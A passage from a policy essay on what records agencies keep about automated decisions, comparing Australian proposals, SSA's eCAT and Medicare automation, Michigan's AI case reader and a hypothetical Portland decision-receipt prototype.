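From 10 December 2026, agencies and many companies must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their automated decision programs use and what kinds of significant decisions those programs make. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a decision that a person makes. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains that the duty applies whether the decision's effect is good or bad. The claimant could therefore learn that the agency uses tax data to calculate debts, but not whether it did so in her case.

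Agencies have not been very open so far about automating decisions. In October 2025 the OAIC reviewed the websites of 23 agencies authorised under 64 statutes to automate decisions. Four disclosed in their required public information that they did so. Nine others mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and ten did not mention the subject. None had published a policy on automated decisions.

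The 17 percent is easy to misread because an agency with the authority to automate decisions may not use it. Ky Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*, for instance, reported that at least 23 agencies used automated decision-making, when the OAIC had found only that they were allowed to. The OAIC also searched for outside evidence, such as news articles, and identified two more of them that were probably automating decisions without disclosing it. It found no evidence either way for the other 17 and did not ask them. Four of the six agencies known or thought to automate decisions had disclosed it, but the true disclosure rate could be much lower.

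Under Australia's freedom of information law, an agency's unpublished rule must not disadvantage someone who could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about the rule. This gives agencies a reason to disclose more. The OAIC thinks they may sometimes need to publish information about a system's data as well as its rules. If Centrelink had clearly announced that it would average annual income, for example, a student with a summer job might have known to keep her payslips.

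### Proposals for an Australian law

In November 2024 the Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on a common legal framework with its paper *Use of automated decision-making by government*. The department was considering transparency measures and safeguards, including letting independent experts examine agencies' rules and algorithms.

The OAIC's response came closest to proposing a determination record. It suggested a duty to record systems' inputs and where they came from. It also recommended that people who ask for an explanation get one good enough to let them use their review rights. A separate recording standard would support a central register of systems, including notices of unexpected harm.

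The OAIC also found a gap involving contractors. Agencies must be able to obtain certain documents from a contractor when someone requests them under the freedom of information law. But this requirement covers only contracts for services to the public, so a company that supplies a risk score to an agency might fall outside it. In that case, the agency would have the score on file, but the applicant could not obtain the information behind it. The OAIC suggested that contractors keep audit logs and preserve access to their systems.

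More than a year later, the government was still promising a framework. In July 2026, it listed one among its AI safety priorities, with the Attorney-General to lead the work, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025) reported that the government had also indicated support for a right to request meaningful information about significant automated decisions.

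Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own proposal on 7 September 2026, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. She says in Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that it would set one standard for the whole of government. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary, lists these main parts:

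- Agencies could not generally automate discretionary judgments, though there would be exceptions.
- They would have to assess the risks before automating a significant action.
- People affected would get notice and a meaningful explanation.
- A human would have to be able to override high-risk automation.
- The Commonwealth Ombudsman would audit systems, and a public register would list them.

This would cover the software's role and improve review. The regulator had also proposed a duty to store the source of each fact. Neither Kate Chaney MP's account nor the summary lists that duty, although an agency might need those sources to give a meaningful explanation. The bill would regulate automation that other laws authorise, so the existing deeming clauses could still name a department head as the author.

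Chaney's main example is aged care, where a tool calculates people's support from a human assessor's answers. For almost a year, officials could not override a result they thought was wrong. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and pressure in the Senate, the government allowed changes, but only to results that are "clearly incorrect".

A similar problem could arise in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) described plans, as they stood in March, under which the Administrative Review Tribunal could only tell the agency to reassess the person and enter the answers into the tool again. The tribunal can usually substitute its own decision for the agency's, but it would have little use for that power here. UTS (2026) criticised another change, proposed in a bill before parliament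 in June, that would replace ordinary internal review of automated decisions with intervention when the agency's chief executive saw fit. Parliament passed NDIS changes in August, according to Ky Free Press.

### Should the fields be in a statute?

The government is unlikely to support Chaney's bill. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General told Ky Free Press that the department was still consulting to ensure its own framework was "appropriate, effective, and durable". There are some good arguments for giving agencies flexibility. The department has noted that most federal systems apply fairly simple rules, such as a formula for a rate of payment. Chaney's definition of automated decision-making includes paying a Medicare rebate after a doctor's visit, and few patients would read a full record of that. Rigid rules could also duplicate existing duties under privacy and freedom of information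 law, a risk the OAIC itself raised.

Timing is another reason for flexibility. The Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025) reproduces a question from the consultation about whether agencies should choose when to notify people. Someone about to lose a payment needs notice beforehand, but someone who gets an instant approval can find out afterwards. When its technology changes, an agency can also revise guidance within weeks, whereas amending a statute might take years.

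Australia has already tried guidance, which is the case against relying on it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman published a guide to automated decisions in 2007, eight years before Robodebt began. The guide is still voluntary, and Chaney writes that nobody knows whether agencies follow it. The government's newer AI policy is mandatory for agencies but excludes systems that only apply fixed rules, so it would not have covered Robodebt. The Law Council of Australia's *Use of Automated Decision-making by Government* calls a consistent framework "imperative".

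The two sides also differ over what the government has promised. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that Chaney told parliament the government had accepted the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations for a legal framework and a monitoring body, but had implemented neither. The Law Council of Australia describes a more cautious commitment, to consider opportunities for legislative reform.

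If the law had required Robodebt's records to include the evidence for each averaged income, an auditor could have found thousands of empty entries without having to decide what social security law meant. Such a requirement would not have been enough to stop the scheme, because a government that ignored social security law could presumably have ignored a recording duty too.

A sensible compromise would put a few required fields in the statute and leave their format to guidance. For any decision against a person, the law could require the agency to record the sources, the inferred results and how it reached them, the software's role, and the reviewer's powers. Records for routine payments could be much shorter, as in the Canadian model. The Ombudsman would also need enough staff to read some of the records.

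### Duties field by field

Of the main duties compared in the table, those in France, Canada and the EU are strongest on sources and inferences. But they mostly require the agency to give the person an explanation, so the agency has to work out for itself what to keep. The consent column has the least in it, partly because agencies usually rely on a statute rather than consent.

| Jurisdiction | Author | Sources | Inferences | Software's role | Review power | Consent |
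|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Usually the official's name, position and signature | Data and their sources, on request | Parameters, weights and operations, on request | Notice in the decision; degree and manner of contribution, on request | Software alone cannot decide the appeal against a fully automated decision | Proof, where the agency relies on consent |
| Canada (federal directive) | A human makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Data, source and method of collection | Criteria, operations and output | Part of the explanation | The person must learn how to challenge the decision | Not a field in the explanation |
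| European Union | Left mainly to national law | Available information on where personal data came from, on request | Procedure and principles actually applied, for fully automated decisions | Explanation for high-risk AI, once that duty applies | Human intervention in fully automated decisions | Proof, where the agency relies on consent |
| United Kingdom | No general field for the individual decision-maker | Available information on where personal data came from, on request | Information about the logic of fully automated decisions | Notice of fully automated significant decisions | Human intervention and a chance to contest | Proof, where the agency relies on consent |
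| United States (federal) | Set by each programme's law | Independent verification of many benefit matches | No general duty | No general duty to tell the person | Human review and appeal for high-impact AI, where appropriate | Written consent for some disclosures, with many exceptions |
| Australia (now) | Often a deemed author | Evidence behind the findings, where an Act requires reasons | Findings of fact, where an Act requires reasons | A general description in the privacy policy from 10 December 2026 | Set by each Act | Needed for some uses of data; no general record of it |
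| Australia (Chaney's bill) | Human accountability | No separate duty listed | Meaningful explanation | Notice to the person and a public register | Human override for high-risk systems | No separate duty listed |

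## Records that agencies have used or tried

Some agencies built parts of a determination record without a law requiring it. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has used a structured record in disability cases for more than fifteen years, and auditors have tested some of its effects.

### Social Security's disability explanation

The Social Security Administration (SSA) receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year. Examiners in state offices make the first decision, using a five-step test. They ask whether the claimant is working, whether she has a severe impairment, whether it is on SSA's list of disabling conditions, whether she could do her old job, and whether she could do any other job.

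In the mid-2000s SSA built eCAT, the electronic Claims Analysis Tool. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an electronic questionnaire that takes examiners through the steps and stores their answers as structured data. The next screen depends on the last answer, so if the examiner enters that the claimant is working, for example, eCAT brings up questions about the work. At the end it produces a document called the Disability Determination Explanation.

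The Social Security Administration's *Documenting the Rationale in Adult Initial Claims* (2026) requires examiners, when explaining a decision, to cite the source and arrival date of each piece of evidence and to document their attempts to get anything missing. They must also explain how they resolved disputed points and how persuasive they found each medical opinion. They may not use stock phrases such as "the individual's symptoms have been considered". When the case closes, the explanation goes into the claimant's electronic folder.

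These rules nearly separate sourced facts from human findings. A doctor's report has a source and a date, and the examiner records their view of it separately, with reasons.

The examiner normally signs the claim, and a medical or psychological consultant signs the medical assessment. Under the Social Security Administration's *General* (2025), another part of the manual, the examiner may help fill in the medical evaluation form but cannot sign it, and cannot edit it after the consultant has signed.

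The weight a judge gives to part of an explanation can depend on who wrote it. In 2011 SSA was letting examiners at 20 sites decide many claims without a consultant's signature. A judge who heard appeals complained that it was hard to tell whether a consultant or an examiner had written an assessment. The judge had to treat a consultant's assessment as a medical opinion but could not give any weight to an examiner's. Other judges, unfamiliar with the explanation, wrote that a file contained no medical opinion when the explanation included one. SSA had to send hearing offices a memo telling them where to find it.

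### What auditors measured

These complaints come from the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011). The auditors randomly sampled 500 initial decisions that examiners had made without a consultant's signature. They sampled another 500 decisions on appeal, nearly all in Virginia and Connecticut, where eCAT had started earliest.

| | With eCAT | Without eCAT |
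|---|---|---|
| **First decisions** | 366 | 134 |
| Approved | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Average time | 81 days | 72 days |
| Required issues left unaddressed | 0 | 11 |
| **Decisions on appeal** | 331 | 169 |
| Approved | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Average time | 297 days | 400 days |

The auditors looked for four issues in the first decisions, such as whether the examiner had assessed the claimant's account of her symptoms. The clearest result is that examiners who used eCAT never skipped a relevant issue. But the auditors checked only whether the file dealt with each issue, not whether the examiner had dealt with it correctly or reached the right decision.

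The approval rates are harder to interpret. The auditors suggested that eCAT brought approvals closer to the national average, which was 35.7 percent for first decisions in 2010. But an average is a poor standard of correctness. If the other examiners were right to approve half of their claims, moving towards the average would mean more wrongful refusals. The 11-point gap in first decisions is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 10 points, and the 8-point gap on appeal is within the margin of error.

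Examiners in the first sample could choose whether to use eCAT, and the auditors did not check how experienced those examiners were. The two groups of examiners may therefore have differed, even though their claimants looked similar.

Cases with eCAT took 9 days longer at the start but 103 fewer days on appeal. Judges said the explanation helped them identify the deciding issues in a case and the records to request. Fewer of the eCAT cases needed a hearing, which may account for some of the time saved. The saving may not be as large elsewhere, but some saving is plausible because judges may not have to work out reasons that the examiner has already written down.

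The auditors also wrote to 75 judges and attorney advisers, and 52 answered. Twenty-eight called the explanation an improvement, eight partly agreed and eleven did not. Thirty-six found it sufficient to follow the examiner's steps. One who found it insufficient said that the "cookie-cutter approach" made it too easy to give quick answers with little comment.

*The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), an earlier review by SSA's Office of the Inspector General, found a worse problem. Auditors visited seven sites, including a state agency where only one of four offices had received training from SSA's eCAT team. At the other three, most examiners decided the claim first and then filled in eCAT to match, so the explanation did not always give their full reasons. The finished document would have looked much the same if they had used eCAT to reach the decision.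 The review also mentions a 2008 study at one site, which found no significant change in the quality of claims that went through eCAT.

eCAT made files more complete and probably easier to review, but the published evidence does not establish that it made decisions more accurate. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it did, because SSA lists the eCAT data as non-public for privacy or security reasons.

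The structured data did help SSA find patterns. Its Appeals Council, which reviews judges' decisions, built a similar questionnaire based on a decision tree of about 2,000 types of decision. The council could then chart each court's reasons for returning cases. Glaze and colleagues write that nearly all the errors the council found were inadvertent. Adjudicators had developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, gave an acceptable result. The council used the data to design training and rewrite unclear guidance, which it could hardly have done from free-form memos.

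### Does the form limit the reasons?

Eli Talbert, a data scientist, argued in Tech Policy Press in May 2026 that a tool like eCAT also determines which reasons can enter the file. His example is a change SSA made in version 9.0. SSA's medical-vocational rules combine a claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work history. Some direct a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled", while in other cases an examiner uses a rule only as a framework for her own judgment. Version 9.0 stopped examiners from "inadvertently" using Rule 204.00, which concerns people who can still do heavy work, to direct a decision. SSA did this by changing the software, without changing the regulation.

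Talbert thinks that such a change can amount to a new rule, for which US agencies must usually give public notice and invite comments. He would apply this where three conditions hold:

1. Officials have to use the system for decisions that affect people's benefits, liberty or other protected interests.
2. Its design limits lawful lines of reasoning across many cases.
3. Its output becomes part of the official record that courts review.

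If all three hold, he wants agencies to disclose the order of the screens and the points where the software blocks an option. He would require notice and comment for major changes but not for minor changes to the interface.

He expects SSA to reply that eCAT only organises examiners' individual judgments, and that agencies do not need public comment to change their internal procedures. He answers that the constraint is in place before an examiner opens any case, and that she cannot adjust it when a case is unusual.

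The Rule 204.00 example does not fully support Talbert's argument. The word "inadvertently" suggests that SSA was preventing a mistake, and Talbert does not show that examiners could lawfully have used the rule in the way version 9.0 blocked. If they could not, the change removed an error and left every lawful argument available. Talbert calls ICE's removal of "release" from its risk tool the stronger case.

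He also writes that the explanation is what courts see. But a claimant normally has a hearing before she can sue, and she can raise a missing argument there. The claimants most exposed to a badly designed screen are therefore those who never appeal, so no court will see their files.

SSA could also point out that the explanation has a section where examiners explain in their own words how they used their judgment. That section is a safeguard as long as the software also lets them choose the outcome their words support. The case of the untrained examiners in 2011 is also relevant here, because people who find a form awkward may reach their decision without it and then write whatever it accepts.

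SSA could settle much of this dispute by publishing a list of the options that each version of the software blocks and the regulation that justifies each block. A lawyer could then use the version number in the claimant's file to check whether the software had ruled out the claimant's argument.

The same question applies to SSA's newer software, the Disability Case Processing System, which, like eCAT, has set sections, checkboxes and lists of permitted outcomes. Talbert describes eCAT as mandatory, but the current instructions for writing the explanation refer to the newer system, and SSA has removed references to eCAT from at least one other section of its manual.

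### Searching a thousand pages

A claimant's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, about 80 percent of them unstructured, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). Some state examiners search these records with an AI tool called IMAGEN (Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation).

IMAGEN turns medical records into searchable text and picks out important clinical findings. According to an account quoted in *IMAGEN How Skeptical I Am* (2021), a post on a Social Security news blog, it also recognises synonyms and abbreviations and can suggest which of SSA's listed conditions to consider. Seventeen states had it by then. A claimant whose condition meets a listing qualifies without further assessment of the work she could do, so a good suggestion could save her months. Social Security Administration (2024) says in an inventory entry that the tool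 will provide a foundation for "machine-based decisional guidance", which goes well beyond search.

SSA does not appear to have published a rule requiring examiners to mark IMAGEN's output in the file. It instructs examiners to include in the explanation the source and date of the evidence and the listing they considered. The instructions do not require them to state whether IMAGEN found the evidence or suggested the listing. SSA keeps some staff instructions internal, so an unpublished rule may exist.

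For evidence that the examiner cites, this makes little difference. If she cites a test result on page 640, a judge can turn to that page, however she found the result. It matters more when the tool misses evidence. Suppose a poor scan makes a second test result unreadable to IMAGEN, and the examiner relies on the search. Her explanation will look just like that of an examiner who read all 1,000 pages and thought the second result unimportant. To tell the two cases apart, a judge would need to know which version of the tool she used, what she searched for, what it suggested and which pages she opened. Software could log all of this automatically.

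At hearings, SSA uses a different tool, Insight, to check draft decisions for roughly 30 kinds of quality problems. SSA has told the academy's task force that it might use generative AI to help write decisions. If it does, the explanation will need an entry for who or what drafted the reasons, in addition to the two signatures.

### Medicare claims that no one handles

Since 13 December 2025, SSA has let software alone decide some applications for Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. SSA marks the cases decided this way.

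The Social Security Administration uses software to process some Medicare-only claims filed online, according to its instructions, *Technology Assisted Adjudication (TAA) for Standard Medicare-Only Internet Claims (iClaims)* (2026), as revised on 30 January 2026. The software takes only "standard" claims. Among other things, the applicant must be a US citizen by birth, live in the United States, prefer English, and be applying for the first time, within the seven months around becoming eligible. The software checks the claim against government records. If it finds no problem, it completes the claim and sets up the person's benefit record. Otherwise, it sends the claim to staff with a list of issues to resolve.

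Staff who open a finished claim can see a copy of the application, the award notice and the unit code, which identifies the office handling the claim. On an automated claim, the code should read "CCETAA". Of the live systems covered here, this code comes closest to recording that no person considered the case. It is clearer than Michigan's "batch" because SSA's published instructions explained what the code meant.

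The code shows only who has the claim now, so changing it can erase the record of who had it before. Under the instructions, a technician who takes over a claim the software cannot finish replaces "CCETAA" with her own office's code. A separate worksheet entry, "TAA Claim", probably leaves some trace of the software's part. Keeping both codes, each with its date, would be safer.

SSA also removed the remarks screen from this online application on 31 January 2026. The message gives no reason, but free text is hard for fixed rules to process. An applicant with an unusual history now has one less place to explain it, and people who read the file later can't know what she would have written there.

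This is a sensible place to start automating, since the software approves straightforward claims and passes doubtful ones to people. Mistakes are still possible, for example about when coverage starts. GovCIO Media's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization* reports that SSA had processed more than 340,000 Medicare claims through what appears to be the same system, and was extending it to some retirement claims. That figure measures volume, and estimating the error rate would require checking a sample of finished claims.

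In May 2026 SSA replaced the public instructions with a version marked "SEN", its label for sensitive instructions that only staff may read. The public can no longer check whether the software still marks its cases or which claims it now decides.

### Michigan's new case reader

Michigan's food-assistance tool leaves the decision to staff, so its role in a case is harder to see. David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators that staff could check relatively few cases by hand. The AI case reader could scan every case before payment and direct staff to those most likely to contain a payment error. The department also uses software to read documents such as pay stubs and enter the information, which staff can verify.

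Michigan has a strong financial reason to do this, because a new federal law makes states pay part of the cost of food assistance according to their payment error rates. Wrongly rejecting an applicant does not count as an error under the law, according to the Brookings Institution, cited in Daily Press. A state could therefore lower its error rate with a tool that finds overpayments but often misses wrongful rejections. To detect this, an auditor would need each file to show whether the tool had flagged a payment as too high or too low, and what the worker did about it.

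Knezek also said the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud", but the error rate does not measure fraud. A family that reports a pay rise late may cause a payment error without intending to cheat. MiDAS treated discrepancies as dishonesty. The easiest way to avoid repeating that is for the new tool to record "income differs from pay stub" and for a person to make any finding about intent.

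Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, pointed out that fraud is rare, which makes false alarms common. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 households commit fraud, and that a tool catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 585 households, and 495 of them would be innocent. A worker who saw only the word "flagged" might well assume that most of the 585 had committed fraud.

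The department did not disclose the tool's accuracy in its answers to reporters. When they asked whether applicants knew about the AI, a spokesperson said that applicants are told their information may be verified "through data matching and review processes". Few people would guess from this that a language model might be reading their file. The spokesperson did not say whether the tool's flags stay in the file. If the flags are not kept, an applicant who appeals will find only the worker's decision, and Michigan will be unable to show that its staff ever disagreed with the tool.

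### Portland's rule and a hypothetical receipt

Portland, Oregon, has a rule that covers AI in individual decisions, but the most detailed example of a notice under it is fictional.

The city's Administrative Rule BTS-4.04 took effect on 6 March 2026. According to *Decision Receipts* (2026), it requires the city to disclose its use of AI, publish an inventory of approved systems, and have people review AI's work in proportion to the risk. The rule prohibits automating a decision without appropriate human review if the decision could significantly affect someone's health, safety, rights or finances. The inventory has one entry, Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Like other public registers, it does not cover individual cases.

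*Decision Receipts* is an independent prototype from a civic hackathon in August 2026, and Portland is not piloting it. Its pages copy the design of the city's real pages, but the AI systems, people and cases are hypothetical. Portland does not use AI to review land-use applications.

The prototype adds a section to the notice that a resident would receive anyway, with answers to six questions:

1. What did the city decide?
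2. Did software play a part, and if so, which system?
3. What did the system do, and what were its limits?
4. Which facts did it rely on, and what was the source of each?
5. Who made the final decision?
6. How can the resident contest the decision or fix an error?

The record has three levels of detail. The first is a short set of answers in plain language. The second adds the factors considered, how much each one mattered, where each fact came from and what the human reviewer did. The third is a complete, time-stamped list of events. The web page, the event list and the paper attachment all draw on one data file, so the resident and the auditor should see the same events.

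In the main example, two homeowners want to turn their garage into a small dwelling, closer to the boundary than the zoning code allows. City records say their house was built in 1923. A screening program checks the application and the records, and flags a possible historic building because 1923 is more than 80 years ago. It recommends requiring a historic assessment before the owners can get a building permit. The planner accepts this and approves the project on that condition.

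*Notice of a Type II Decision in Your Neighborhood* (2026), the mock notice, lists nine steps and labels each one as taken by the system or by a human. The system takes the first six in 85 seconds, and the planner takes the last three over more than three weeks. The notice also names the planner who made the decision and states that he acts by authority of the department's director.

The house was built in 1993. The notice gives the year as 1923 and shows that it was imported from the county assessor and never confirmed on site, so the owners can spot the mistake and report it. The city then issues an amended decision without the condition. In this example, 1923 is a sourced fact that is wrong, and "possible historic building" is an inferred result that depends on it. If the notice had contained only the inference, the owners would have had to argue about the house's architecture instead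 of correcting the year.

Under the example's own rules, requesting a correction does not extend the appeal deadline, which is two weeks after the city mails the notice. If the city took three weeks to check the year, the owners would have to pay $250 to appeal before the check was finished or risk losing the right to appeal, though they would get the money back if they won. The notice directs appeals to a Hearings Officer but does not specify whether the officer can remove the condition or only send the case back.

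The event list also does not show what the planner looked at before he found the year "plausible but unconfirmed". An assessor's website or a photograph might have revealed a 1990s house. According to the notice, the program did not consider the property's value, but the event list shows only that the program read the city's property record, which might contain the value. To support the notice's claim, the list would have to name the fields the program read.

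The mock notice is also inconsistent with *Development Review Triage* (2026), the prototype's page about the same program. The notice gives 2 March 2026 as the date the program went into service, while the page gives June as the date it was first deployed. This is harmless in a demonstration, but it could matter a great deal in a real dispute about which version was running. A shared data file for the case does not keep the documents about the system consistent.

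The data format requires every file to be labeled hypothetical or real, a feature worth copying because it should stop someone from mistaking a sample for a live case. The prototype's totals, including 38 recommendations that staff overrode, are also invented and should not be cited as evidence. *Decision Receipts* reports no test with residents, so it is unknown whether people would understand or use the six answers.

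### Which fields have been tried

Agencies publish little about the inside of their case files, so some of the missing entries may exist out of public view. On the published evidence, parts of the record have got this far:

| Part of the record | Furthest known use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human decider | Live | The signatures in SSA disability cases |
| Sign that no person decided | Live | The "CCETAA" code on Medicare claims |
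| Sources and dates of evidence | Live | SSA's disability explanation |
| Human findings, with reasons | Live | SSA's disability explanation |
| What AI contributed to a person's decision | Demonstration | The Portland prototype |
| Links from an AI output to its inputs | Demonstration | The Portland prototype |
| Software version, in the person's own file | Demonstration | The Portland prototype |
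| Unedited AI draft, kept with the final text | None known | Nevada's appeals project could do this |
| Options that the software offered or blocked | None known | |
| The next reviewer's exact powers | None known as a stored field | Notices usually name only the next step |
| Consent, linked to the decision it affected | None known | Louisiana's payroll check obtained consent, but no published account links it to a decision record |

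The records now in use mostly describe what people did, or cases that software handled entirely. In other cases, AI assists staff, such as when a model flags a food-assistance case or suggests a listing for a disability claim. No agency described here has shown that it records the software's part in such cases in the affected person's file. SSA and Michigan could probably start with little new technology, since their tools already produce the search results and flags. The agencies would need to save these with the case.
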